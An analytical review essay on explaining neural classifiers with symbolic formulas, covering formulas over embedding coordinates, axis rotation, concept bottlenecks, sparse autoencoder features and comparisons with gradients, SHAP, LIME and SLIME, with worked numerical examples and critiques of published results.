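When the goal is prediction, a teacher network can help only if data are limited or noisy, or if the search fails to find the best formula. With unlimited data and a perfect search, fitting the true values directly would find the formula of a given size with the lowest expected error, and no formula of that size fitted to a network's outputs could be more accurate.

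The low R² values for direct fitting, 0.427 for house prices and 0.097 for concrete, may reflect a limited search, since Dhar and colleagues ran their genetic algorithm for only ten generations with the four arithmetic operations. On the same concrete data, Crabbe and colleagues copied an ordinary network with an R² of 0.538, and their formulas reached 0.533 against the true values. The two studies used different kinds of formula and different searches, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of copying, but it does show that a short formula can do far better than 0.097. Dhar and colleagues also report that formulas copied from smoothed teachers beat direct fitting for house prices when they switched to PySR, though they give that result only as a graph.

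A teacher network helps most when its structure splits one hard search into several easy ones. Tan and colleagues trained a network to predict how particles move under forces between them. One part of the network computes the force between two particles, and another computes a particle's motion from the sum of the forces. If each part had 1,000 candidate formulas, a search on the raw data would have to cover a million combinations, while copying the parts separately would leave only 2,000 candidates. In their experiments, the search found the correct force laws from the network's parts, but they report that it fails on the raw data. A linear probe on an embedding doesn't help in this way because it has no intermediate parts to copy.

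A trained network can also supply data. In another experiment by Tan and colleagues, the networks learned from only ten measurements of a physical system and from the equation that governs it. They could then generate as many training points as the search needed, and the search recovered the exact solutions. This success was partly due to the known equation, which a direct fit to the ten points would not have used. Abroshan and colleagues mention a more ordinary case, in which the training data are private and outsiders can only send inputs to the finished model.

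None of these reasons applies strongly to the benchmarks that Khorshidi and colleagues used, which have between 10,000 and a million labelled examples. Fitting the labels directly makes sense there if the formula itself is to be the classifier. ECSEL, the classifier built from signomial equations, also uses the formula as a model in its own right. The logits of a good linear probe might still be easier to fit than bare labels. Running the same search with the same budget on the labels and then on the logits would test this.

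Fitting a formula directly to the data is the wrong way to explain an existing network, however accurate the formula, as Wetzel's test with two equally predictive products showed. Tan and colleagues cite an example from physics in which researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the motion of planets, and it predicted well. Formulas fitted to its predictions gave a different force law for each sample of data instead of Newton's law of gravitation. A formula fitted to the planets' true motion could have recovered Newton's law, but it would have misdescribed the network.

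## What a formula over embedding coordinates tells a reader

The formula for particle jets had named inputs, but a formula for film reviews contains embedding coordinates identified only by number, such as d687 and d112. Khorshidi and colleagues therefore describe each coordinate's role in their formulas, using a score for its importance and two curves for its effect.

### Contribution scores

The score averages the absolute size of every term that contains the coordinate:

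importance of d_j = (1/N) × Σ_i Σ_k |w_k × t_k(x_i)|

Here t_k is a term, w_k is its weight, and the inner sum covers only the terms that contain d_j. Suppose a logit is 2 × d1 + d1 × d2, and an input has d1 = 1 and d2 = −3. The terms are 2 and −3, so d1 scores 5 and d2 scores 3, although the logit is −1. The same formula can be written as d1 × (2 + d2), which has a single term, so both coordinates score 1. The score depends on how the formula is written, and Khorshidi and colleagues don't say how they split nested fractions into terms.

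The score also includes terms that cancel in the softmax. On MNIST, d618 has the highest score, 29.6, but all ten formulas start with it, so this shared term never affects a prediction. A standardised coordinate that follows a bell curve has an average absolute value of 0.8. If the score adds up all ten formulas, the shared terms contribute about 8 of the 29.6.

### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

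Partial dependence is the average prediction after setting one coordinate to a value v in every input and leaving the other coordinates alone:

PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ_i f(v, other coordinates of input i)

If two coordinates usually rise and fall together, this average includes many combinations that never occur. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects, or ALE, to avoid them. The calculation has three steps:

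1. Divide the coordinate's range into bins. Khorshidi and colleagues use 20, each with about the same number of inputs.
2. For each input in a bin, calculate how much the prediction changes when the coordinate moves from the bin's lower edge to its upper edge.
3. Average the changes within each bin, add up the averages from left to right, and shift the curve so that its mean is zero.

Each input contributes only to the part of the curve near its own value. Suppose the prediction is (d1 − d2)³ and the three inputs have (d1, d2) equal to (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). To get the partial dependence at d1 = 1, we set d1 to 1 in all three inputs and average the predictions. These are 8, 1 and 0, so the partial dependence is 3.

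| Value of d1 | Partial dependence | ALE with very narrow bins |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 |

The partial dependence curve rises steeply, although the formula predicts zero for every input in the data. Six of the nine combinations the curve averages over, such as d1 = 1 with d2 = −1, aren't in the data. The ALE curve is flat because the formula's slope is zero wherever d1 equals d2, as it does throughout the data. Both curves are correct, but they measure different things. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that different kinds of importance scores can also disagree drastically when inputs are highly correlated.

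### A rising coordinate, a falling one and an irregular one

Khorshidi and colleagues report that, in all five data sets, the two most important coordinates have nearly monotone effects in opposite directions, and the third is less regular. They measure monotonicity as the absolute rank correlation between a coordinate's value and the height of its curve, so a curve that never changes direction scores 1. The top two coordinates score at least 0.95 on both curves in every data set.

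| Data set | Rising | Falling | Third | Third's score, partial dependence | Third's score, ALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | d687 | d112 | d459 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| 20 Newsgroups | d112 | d687 | d700 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| MNIST | d618 | d303 | d782 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | d721 | d812 | d404 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| COCO captions | d1100 | d400 | d800 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

They conclude that the formulas rely mostly on two nearly linear axes and use the third for corrections. On SST-2, the average predicted probability changes by about 0.52 over the range of either d687 or d112.

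The table of directions doesn't specify a class, so the directions are less informative than they seem. With two classes, the curve for "positive" is the mirror image of the curve for "negative", so a coordinate that raises one probability lowers the other. With more classes, the probabilities still add up to one, so no coordinate can raise them all. In the MNIST formulas, for example, d303 adds to the logits of the first and fifth classes and subtracts from those of the second and eighth.

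The two text tasks also share the same two leading coordinates, in reverse order. Both tasks use ModernBERT, so d687 is the same coordinate in each. A reader who named it "positive sentiment" from the film reviews would have to explain why it is also one of the two most important coordinates for sorting newsgroup posts by topic.

For d700 on 20 Newsgroups, partial dependence shows a moderate trend and ALE shows almost none. Khorshidi and colleagues attribute the difference to correlation between d700 and other coordinates, as in the toy example. This is plausible, but the curves could differ for other reasons. The paper describes the effect of d700 as U-shaped, and the effect is small, with an area of 0.35 between its ALE curve and zero, compared with 3.45 for d112. Rank correlation ignores the size of each change, so small wiggles in a shallow curve can change it a lot.

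The two curves may also be on different scales. The partial dependence curves show probabilities, but the ALE curve for d1100 in the caption task has an area of about 3.07. That coordinate comes from a unit-length vector, so it lies between −1 and 1, and the curve's average distance from zero must be above 1.5. Accumulated changes in a logit could easily be that large, but in a probability they rarely would be. If the ALE curves show logits, some of the difference for d700 could come from the softmax.

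### What the formulas do show

A formula supports some exact statements about the classifier it defines. The SST-2 formulas contain 31 coordinates, so changing any of the other 737 cannot change their output. Interactions are visible too. In the first MNIST formula, for example, the effect of d901 depends on three other coordinates:

d618 + d303 − (d12 × d901) / (d618 + d303 − 1.73)

With d618 = 1, d303 = 0.5, d12 = 0.46 and d901 = 1, the logit is 3.5. Changing d901 to −1 lowers it to −0.5. A reader can calculate both values by hand and check them against a program's output. In a linear probe, the effect of one coordinate on a logit does not depend on the values of the others.

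The formulas also show which coordinates the classes share. On MNIST, d618 and d303 appear in all ten formulas, five others appear in two each, and the remaining ten in one each. For example, d447 appears only in the second and eighth formulas, which would be for the digits 1 and 7 if the formulas are in numerical order. It may respond to a stroke that both digits have, which someone could test on images. The two caption formulas use 19 coordinates each and share only four (d400, d500, d800 and d1100), although Khorshidi and colleagues describe a "large shared core".

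However, some of the printed coordinates follow patterns that a search would be very unlikely to produce. For CIFAR-10, the third class's formula uses d301, d302, d303 and the constant 0.3. The fourth uses d401, d402, d403 and 0.4, and the pattern continues to the tenth, with d1001, d1002, d1003 and 1.0. The order of the classes is arbitrary, so no property of DINOv2 could explain this. Apart from the four shared coordinates, the caption formulas use evenly spaced runs such as d101, d104, d107, d110 and d113.

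Khorshidi and colleagues don't mention these patterns, and say they computed the importances and effect curves from the printed formulas. Until someone reproduces the formulas, the coordinates that appear in them are poor evidence about what the encoders represent.

### The same classifier in rotated coordinates

Even a correct formula would leave d687 unexplained. Khorshidi and colleagues partly concede this, noting that their formulas explain decisions in the embedding space and that linking coordinates to words or image regions requires another attribution method. The formula also covers only the last step of the classification, because d687 is the output of a large encoder.

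A harder problem is that the coordinates may not be the right units to name. An embedding is a point in space, and its coordinates depend on the choice of axes. Suppose the logit is 5 × d1, and we rotate the axes to get two new coordinates:

e1 = 0.6 × d1 + 0.8 × d2

e2 = −0.8 × d1 + 0.6 × d2

Solving for the old coordinate gives d1 = 0.6 × e1 − 0.8 × e2, so the same logit is now

5 × d1 = 3 × e1 − 4 × e2

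| d1 | d2 | e1 | e2 | 5 × d1 | 3 × e1 − 4 × e2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 5 | 5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 1.1 | −5 | −5 |

The rotation leaves the classifier and all distances between inputs unchanged, but it turns a formula with one variable into a formula with two. In 768 dimensions, a rotation could turn it into a formula with 768 variables. A rotation can also introduce interactions, since d1² becomes 0.36 × e1² − 0.96 × e1 × e2 + 0.64 × e2².

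The rotated formula has one rising and one falling coordinate, like the pairs in the embedding study. Such a pair could therefore be a single quantity that lies between two axes. The opposite signs aren't informative either, because reversing the e2 axis would make both coordinates rise.

### Are the axes special?

Naming an encoder's axes makes more sense if training gives those axes a special role. A network's outputs don't show whether it does. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that one can rotate a language model's hidden space, adjust the weights to match, and get exactly the same outputs. Training may still favour some axes over others. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) points out that the axes inside the attention step are arbitrary, but that other parts of a transformer treat each coordinate separately and so depend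 on the choice of axes.

Experiments on image networks found that the coordinate axes matter within a network but differ between networks. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) randomly rotated the internal representation of networks trained on CIFAR-10. Retraining could not undo the rotation, and accuracy fell significantly. Yet the neurons of two separately trained networks matched each other less well than those of two untrained ones, except in the narrowest networks. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) traces special directions to the activation function, which a network usually applies to each coordinate separately. With activation functions that had different preferred directions, the activations clustered around those instead.

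The most direct evidence for language comes from *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, in which de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared 12 language models on 627 sentences. They used some of the sentences to match each coordinate of one model with the most strongly correlated coordinate of another, then measured the correlation on the rest. They also repeated the matching after rotating the axes at random, which would make no difference if the axes were arbitrary.

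The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The gap is small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs of models. The original axes also matched human brain responses and linguistic features, such as ratings of how pleasant a word is, better than random axes did. But in nearly every comparison, the original axes did much worse than the best rotation the researchers could find. De Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical", and they cite similar evidence for vision and hearing networks.

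An encoder's coordinates are therefore probably not arbitrary, but this only weakly supports naming them one at a time. Rotation removed only about 8% of the correlation between models, so a random direction would have worked nearly as well. The 12 models also didn't include ModernBERT, DINOv2 or SigLIP. Khorshidi and colleagues could test their own case by randomly rotating the embeddings and rerunning the search. If the new formulas were as short and accurate as the old ones, the original axes would have no special role in the task.

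Rotation can also make a network easier to read. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) rotated the weights of individual neurons in two language models to find directions that relate strongly to only a few words. Descriptions of neurons based on these directions did two to three times better in head-to-head comparisons than descriptions based on activations. This suggests that one neuron often mixes several readable components, and an embedding coordinate could do the same.

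### Formulas over concept scores

One remedy is to convert the embedding into named quantities and build the formula from those. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes such classifiers as having three parts: a network that computes the embedding, a map from the embedding to concepts, and a map from the concepts to a prediction.

In a concept bottleneck model, researchers choose the concepts in advance, such as "stripes" or "flippers", and train a model to predict them from the embedding. The classifier uses only the predicted concept scores. Training usually requires inputs labelled with every concept, which *DiSciPLE* (2025) notes is expensive. The final step is typically a weighted sum of the scores, but De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) also tried formulas from PySR in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*. They first trained small networks to predict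 classes from the concepts, then replaced these networks with formulas and fine-tuned the constants. The classifier could have up to five sets of formulas, and a selector network chose one set for each image.

| Data set | Concepts | Black-box network | PySR formulas, one set | PySR formulas, best result | Weighted sums, best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 143 | 87.6% | 78.6% | 85.3% | 85.7% |
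| CUB (200 bird species) | 112 | 81.7% | 63.9% | 69.7% | 70.5% |
| AWA2 (50 kinds of animal) | 85 | 97.6% | 97.0% | 97.2% | 97.6% |

Using named inputs barely lowered accuracy on the animals but lowered it by 12 percentage points on the birds. Weighted sums did slightly better than PySR's formulas on all three data sets, so most of the benefit for a reader comes from the names rather than the genetic search.

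The benefit is easy to see in a formula for squirrels, from a version of AWA2 with only nine concepts. With rounded constants, the logit is

1.9 × gray + 1.4 × solitary + 1.3 × paws − 2.5 × hairless − 2.3 × black − 2.3 × plains − 2.0 × fierce − 2.0 × stripes − 1.7 × flippers + 0.5

Anyone who knows about squirrels can agree or disagree with this, but not with a formula in d687 and d112. It is also a weighted sum, although PySR could have used products.

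The selector is much harder to read. With these nine concepts, one set of formulas reached 74.4% accuracy, and two sets reached 96.5%. The concepts were the same, so the extra 22 points depend on how the selector assigns images to formulas. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the selector is a black box, so a reader can follow the chosen formula without knowing why the model chose it.

### Sparse autoencoder features

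A sparse autoencoder finds candidate concepts without labels. It turns an embedding h into a longer list of features z, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the embedding as b + D × z, where b and D are learned. Training minimises

|h − (b + D × z)|² + λ × Σ |z_k|

The first part of the autoencoder's training loss penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises active features. An autoencoder for 768 coordinates might have 8,000 features, with only 50 active for any one text. A person or a language model then reads the texts that activate a feature most and writes a description, such as "complaints about boredom". *Concept frustration* (2026) contrasts this method with concept bottlenecks, because nothing in the autoencoder's training makes its features relevant to the classification task.

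The features aren't guaranteed to be readable either. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, and the training loss doesn't require that. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025), which applies the method to very large images, acknowledges this. The researchers tried several settings and kept one whose features seemed sparse and interpretable enough.

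Results on classification are mixed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) fits a classifier to selected features from a sparse autoencoder applied to a language model's activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies and tried to reconcile the disagreements. Some researchers found that such classifiers did better than classifiers fitted to the model's ordinary activations for the last token. Others combined the ordinary activations from all the tokens, and this stronger baseline reduced the apparent advantage of the sparse features. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the baseline matters, but not that it explains the whole disagreement.

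*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) runs a test close to the one a short formula would need. It classifies SST-2 and three other text data sets with logistic regression on 1, 20 or 100 features, selected by their mutual information with the label. It also fits classifiers to the full activations and to 20 random active features. The random features are an important control because if they did nearly as well as the selected ones, descriptions of the selected ones would explain little. A genetic search could use the 20 selected features as inputs, but it would have to beat the logistic regression to be worth the extra computation.

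### Errors in the names

When a formula's inputs are named concepts, another model has to supply the concept scores, so a formula that relates concepts to classes correctly can still give the wrong answer for an image. In De Santis and colleagues' experiments, the concept scores for PySR's formulas were 99.5% accurate on AWA2, 95.3% on CUB and 78.8% on CIFAR-10. An average image therefore has fewer than one wrong concept out of 85 on AWA2, about five out of 112 on CUB, and about 30 out of 143 on CIFAR-10.

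The effect of an error depends on the formula. If the model fails to detect that a squirrel is gray, the squirrel logit falls by 1.9, but the other concepts may make up for it. A rule that requires every concept to match fails if even one is wrong. If each of 112 concepts is right 95.1% of the time and the errors are independent, all of them are right for only about 0.4% of images. De Santis and colleagues tested a classifier that uses such rules, and on CUB its accuracy was about 0.5%, the same as guessing among 200 species.

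The CIFAR-10 result suggests a less visible error. About a fifth of the concept values were wrong, yet the best PySR formulas were only 2.3 points less accurate than the black-box network. The concept labels came from an automatic method, so some of the "errors" may be mistakes in the labels. Alternatively, the scores may carry information that their names don't describe. A score called "wings" could help to identify aeroplanes by responding to blue sky, and the formula would then be accurate but misleading. (Concept accuracy can also flatter a model: if a concept is absent from 79% of images, always answering "absent" is 79% accurate.)

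Lamsiyah and colleagues treat the description of a sparse autoencoder feature as a hypothesis, and consider it weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples that activate the feature. A better test is to use the description to predict the feature's activity on new inputs, including ones that resemble examples of the concept but lack it. They also cite experiments in which features from networks with random weights scored about as well on some interpretability measures as features from trained ones, so a high score doesn't prove that a feature reflects something the network learned.

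A feature can also be inactive when its concept is present. One cause is absorption, in which a specialised feature activates in place of a broader one on some inputs. For example, a "complaints about boredom" feature might be active for a review while the general "negative opinion" feature stays at zero. A formula that contains only the general feature would then miss the complaint, even though that feature's description looks correct on most other reviews.

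If the formula is meant to explain a teacher, the fidelity test has to include these errors. A researcher would compute the concept scores or features for held-out inputs, put them into the formula, and compare its output with the teacher's logits. Correcting the concepts by hand first would make the formula look more faithful than it is in practice.

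## Formulas compared with attribution methods

Attribution methods give each input feature a score for its part in a single prediction, so someone who only wants to know why a classifier labelled one review "positive" may not need a formula. The features can be words or pixels, as well as the embedding coordinates used in the formulas.

### Gradients, Shapley values and LIME

The function z = 2 × x1 × x2 − x3 is small enough to work out every score by hand. At x1 = 3, x2 = 1 and x3 = 2, it gives 6 − 2 = 4.

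The simplest scores are the slopes that make up the gradient. For z they are 2 × x2, 2 × x1 and −1, so the scores at this point are 2, 6 and −1.

A gradient can miss a feature that has already had its full effect. Suppose a network's output equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 for any larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would have been 0 at x = 0. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) notes that integrated gradients address this problem and plain gradient methods do not. They average the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

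IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, the slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. If f is differentiable everywhere, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains. For z and a baseline of zero, the scores are 3, 3 and −2, which add up to 4.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to model predictions under the name SHAP. The Shapley value of feature i is its average contribution when features become known one at a time, over every possible order:

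φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

Here n is the number of features, S runs over all sets of features that exclude i, and f(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. Suppose the three features of z are independent and average zero. If x1 comes before x2 in the order, it adds nothing, because x2 still counts as zero, but if it comes after x2, it adds 6. Each case covers half of the orders, so x1 scores 3. By the same reasoning, x2 scores 3, and x3 scores −2.

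LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, looks for a simple model that imitates the classifier near one input. *From XAI to Stories* (2026), which calls SHAP and LIME the two most widely adopted methods of this kind, writes the objective as

minimise L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

The simple model g is usually a weighted sum. L is its error on altered copies of the input, π_x gives closer copies more weight, and Ω penalises complexity. If the copies of our example vary each feature independently and symmetrically, and we ignore the penalty, the best weights equal the gradient, which is (2, 6, −1). If the copies are weighted equally and drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the weighted sum has an R² of 0.91. With a standard deviation of 3, R² falls to 0.53, because the product has a larger effect further from the point.

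### What the scores leave out

A reader might use these scores to predict the output after a change. With the gradient, the prediction is the old output plus the sum of each feature's slope times its change. With Shapley values, it is the old output minus the scores of the features set to zero.

| Change to the input | Actual z | Forecast from the gradient | Forecast from Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
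| Set x3 to 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Set x1 to 0 | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Set x1 and x2 to 0 | −2 | −8 | −2 |

The gradient fails when both factors of the product change, and Shapley values fail when only one does. The formula gives all three answers.

The scores fail because they don't show that z multiplies x1 by x2. The function x1 + 3 × x2 − x3 has the same Shapley values at this point, but setting x1 to zero changes its output to 1, whereas z changes to −2. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, states that the method does not address interactions between features.

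Some extensions of SHAP score interactions. For x1 and x2, one score is the output with both features known, minus the outputs with each known alone, plus the output with neither known, which gives 6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 6. This reveals the interaction, but only at one input, and an embedding has hundreds of thousands of feature pairs to check.

Shapley values also depend on what counts as an average input. Suppose x1 and x2 averaged 1 instead of 0, with the same function and input. Then x2 would already be at its average and would score 0, while x1 would score 4.

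The first MNIST formula shows how much a list of scores can hide:

d618 + d303 − (d12 × d901) / (d618 + d303 − 1.73)

With d618 = 1, d303 = 0.5, d12 = 0.46 and d901 = 1, the logit is 3.5. Measured from a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are 1.44, 0.85, 0.61 and 0.61, so all four coordinates seem to support the class. Yet raising d618 to 1.3 lowers the logit to −4.8, because the denominator changes sign. Extrapolating from the gradient also gives the wrong direction, a rise to 6.4. Someone with the formula can check how close the denominator is to zero.

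### Turning a formula into scores

A formula can also supply scores for individual predictions. A Taylor expansion rewrites it in terms of distances from a chosen point. For z at the point above, the expansion is

z = 4 + 2 × (x1 − 3) + 6 × (x2 − 1) − (x3 − 2) + 2 × (x1 − 3) × (x2 − 1)

The coefficients of the single features form the gradient, and the last term is the interaction. This expansion is exact because z has no terms above second order. For most formulas, a second-order expansion is only a local approximation.

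Shapley values are also much easier to compute for a short formula, because the number of feature sets to evaluate doubles with each added feature. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact computation is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. The usual approximations assume that the features are independent and the model is linear. The MNIST formula above has four coordinates, so exact computation requires evaluating only 16 sets.

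Shapley values don't depend on how the formula is written, unlike the contribution scores that Khorshidi and colleagues use. In the earlier example, 2 × d1 + d1 × d2 with d1 = 1 and d2 = −3, the Shapley values are 0.5 for d1 and −1.5 for d2. They stay the same when the formula is rewritten as d1 × (2 + d2).

Abroshan and colleagues tested whether scores from a Taylor expansion identify the relevant features. They used three synthetic data sets with ten features each, of which two, four and five were relevant, respectively. For each data set, they trained a network with 200 hidden units and fitted a formula to it. At 1,000 inputs, they ranked the features by their coefficients in the expansion and calculated the median rank of the relevant ones. A perfect method would give median ranks of 1.5, 2.5 and 3 on the three data sets.

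They compared their method with other symbolic methods and four attribution methods: SHAP, LIME, DeepLIFT and L2X. DeepLIFT compares an input with a reference input and traces the differences back through the network, and L2X trains a second model to select informative features.

| Data set | Relevant features | Result for the formulas |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | 2 | Best median rank |
| Nonlinear additive | 4 | Among the best |
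| Switching | 5 | Similar to other symbolic methods; SHAP did better |

Abroshan and colleagues show the ranks only as box plots, so the size of these differences is hard to judge. SHAP may have done better on the switching task because it analyses each input separately, whereas a global formula has to reproduce the switch between features as well as their effects. The test also treats the features that generated the data as the right answer. If a network had learned to use an irrelevant feature, a method that correctly reported this would get a worse score.

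### Local formulas against LIME

SLIME, a method that Fong and Motani proposed in 2025, replaces LIME's weighted sum with a formula. Tan and colleagues include a version in their SymTorch package. It works in three steps:

1. Take the J real inputs nearest to the chosen input x*, and draw synthetic points from a bell curve around x*.
2. Run the network on all of these points.
3. Use PySR to find the formula s that minimises

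Σ_synthetic π(z_i) × [f(z_i) − s(z_i)]² + M × Σ_neighbours [f(z_j) − s(z_j)]²

The weight π(z) = exp(−|x* − z|²/σ²) shrinks with distance, and M sets the importance of the real neighbours.

Tan and colleagues compared SLIME with LIME on networks trained on eight tabular datasets, explaining five random inputs from each. The next table averages their results for the six classification tasks. They measured KL at the explained input and agreement on 500 new points near it, giving closer points more weight.

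| Data set | LIME, KL | SLIME, KL | LIME, agreement | SLIME, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.47 | 0.19 | 67% | 85% |
| Breast cancer | 1.03 | below 0.01 | 62% | 100% |
| German credit | 1.32 | below 0.01 | 81% | 81% |
| Iris | 0.50 | below 0.01 | 70% | 100% |
| Diabetes | 0.36 | below 0.01 | 33% | 99% |
| Wine | 0.92 | below 0.01 | 100% | 100% |

SLIME had the lower KL at 27 of the 30 inputs, and LIME at one. But a close match at the chosen input doesn't guarantee a close match around it. For one German credit applicant, SLIME's KL rounds to zero, yet the formula agrees with the network on only 5% of the neighbourhood, the same share as LIME.

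On the Adult data, Tan and colleagues report an average cross-entropy over the neighbourhood of 3.72 for SLIME and 0.69 for LIME, which contradicts their claim that SLIME outperforms LIME on all the measures. SLIME's average is high mainly because of one input, where it scores 15.94.

On the two regression tasks, house prices and concrete strength, SLIME had a higher R² than LIME at all ten inputs. SLIME's R² ranged from −0.74 to 0.81 and was negative at four inputs, while LIME's ranged from −74 to 0.69.

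Values as low as −74 suggest that the comparison was unfair to LIME, because a weighted sum fitted by least squares to the test neighbourhood should do about as well as a constant, or better. Tan and colleagues ran LIME's software with its default settings, which draw altered copies from the whole spread of the training data, but tested it in SLIME's much narrower neighbourhood. Fitting a weighted sum to SLIME's sample points would show how much of the gain comes from using formulas.

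The gain in fidelity also has a cost for readers. SymTorch's *SupraLocal Interpretable Model Agnostic Explanations (SLIME)*, a guide to the method, claims that there is no loss of interpretability compared with LIME. Yet for one person in the Adult data, SLIME's formula for the probability of the first class is

1 / (x24 + (x33 + x25) × (x38 + 32.90 × (x48 + x47 − 1.03 × (x24 + x49) × (x11 + x61))) + 1.06)

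LIME would give a list of weights for the same features, which is less accurate here but much easier to read.

The guide's example shows how a local formula can mislead. A network separates two interlocking spirals of points. Around one input, PySR finds that the output is class 1 when (0.54 + 0.05 × cos(x1)) × x0 is above 2.91. A simpler formula on the same Pareto front, x0 > 5.84, has an error of only 0.00000004, but PySR selected the longer one because its error was exactly zero. The cosine therefore corrects only points that carry almost no weight, and it is little evidence that the boundary is wavy.

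### Unstable scores and correlated inputs

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs can explain the same prediction differently. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. How much the explanations vary depends on the task. In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), LIME's explanations of fault detection were very consistent between runs. Its explanations of a network that predicted energy use varied more for cases near the boundaries between building types, and LIME's weighted sum fitted poorly because building type had a very non-linear effect. A genetic search for formulas is also random, so repeating the run is a sensible check.

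Kernel SHAP, the standard version of SHAP, can evaluate the classifier on combinations of feature values that never occur. To find the expected output when some features are unknown, it should average over values that are plausible given the known ones, but it draws the unknown values independently of them.

Vent and colleagues found misleading results of this kind when they applied SHAP to a small network that separates quark jets from gluon jets. Narrow jets are typically quark jets, yet SHAP gave low width a score in favour of gluons. Width and particle count are correlated, and Vent and colleagues blame the independence assumption. A made-up example shows how such a score could arise:

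quark score = width − 2 × particle count

Both inputs average zero and usually rise and fall together. A typical narrow jet has a value of −1 for both, so its quark score is −1 + 2 = 1, with Shapley values of −1 for width and 2 for particle count. The negative Shapley value correctly describes the effect of changing width alone, but a reader could wrongly conclude from it that narrow jets look like gluon jets. The formula makes it easy to check both the effect of width alone and the score of a typical narrow jet.

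Adding further correlated quantities to the jet network reversed the apparent effect of one measure of how spread out the energy is, and changed which quantity ranked first. When Vent and colleagues used three nearly uncorrelated quantities, particle count clearly ranked first, as they expected from physics.

Their formulas agree with this ranking. The best formula using particle count alone has an AUC of 0.839, the highest of the six single-quantity formulas listed. Both methods associate fewer particles with quarks. The ratio r, which describes how energy is spread around the jet's centre, has a secondary role in both. A formula using only r has an AUC of 0.637, but adding r to particle count raises the AUC to 0.860, more than any other second quantity does.

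A feature can have a low Shapley value and still be informative on its own. SHAP gives little importance to D, which measures how unevenly particles share momentum, but D alone has an AUC of 0.807. Adding D to particle count raises the AUC only from 0.839 to 0.844, so most of the information D provides is already in the particle count.

Vent and colleagues applied SHAP and PySR to small networks with different sets of inputs, and applied neither to ParticleNet-Lite itself, so this is not a strict comparison of the two methods. Correlation between inputs also affects formulas. The five searches that produced equally accurate but very different equations used the same correlated inputs, which gave the search many ways to express similar information.

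### Reaching the words and the real network

Attribution has a clear advantage for explaining an existing network, because gradients and SHAP use that network's own outputs. LIME fits a surrogate, but only around one input. With a global formula, every error in the formula carries over to the explanation.

Suppose the network computes z = 2 × x1 × x2 − x3, and the search returns 2 × x1 × x2. If the inputs are independent and standard normal, the formula has an R² of 0.8 even though it omits x3. The Shapley value of x3, computed from the network, would be −2 at our example point.

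*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) found this problem in practice. The researchers fitted several kinds of surrogate to the Schelling model, a simulation of residential segregation, and computed Shapley values for each. The surrogates fell into two groups with different feature rankings. They concluded that, in most cases, their explanations described the surrogate rather than the Schelling model.

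Attribution can also go past the embedding to the original input. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes how SHAP can score every token in a text by its effect on the classifier's final decision. *A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation* (2023) gives an example from 20 Newsgroups, in which a classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 92.4% accuracy. LIME removed words and recorded how the probabilities changed, which exposed a quirk in the data that made the task much easier than it would be in the real world. A formula in d687 and d112 could have reached the same accuracy by exploiting the same quirk, but the equation would not have revealed it.

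Researchers can combine the two approaches. A formula made of arithmetic operations has a gradient wherever its denominators aren't zero, so a researcher can trace its logit back through the frozen encoder to the words. If the formula itself is the classifier, as it is for Khorshidi and colleagues, the attribution explains the real model, with no surrogate error. Division is still a problem for integrated gradients. If the path from the baseline to the input crosses d618 + d303 = 1.73 in the MNIST formula, the gradient grows without limit and the integral generally has no finite value.

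### An experiment on text embeddings

Khorshidi and colleagues did not compare their formulas with any attribution method, and they list word and image-patch attributions as future work. No later comparison on text or image classifiers appears to have been published by December 2026.

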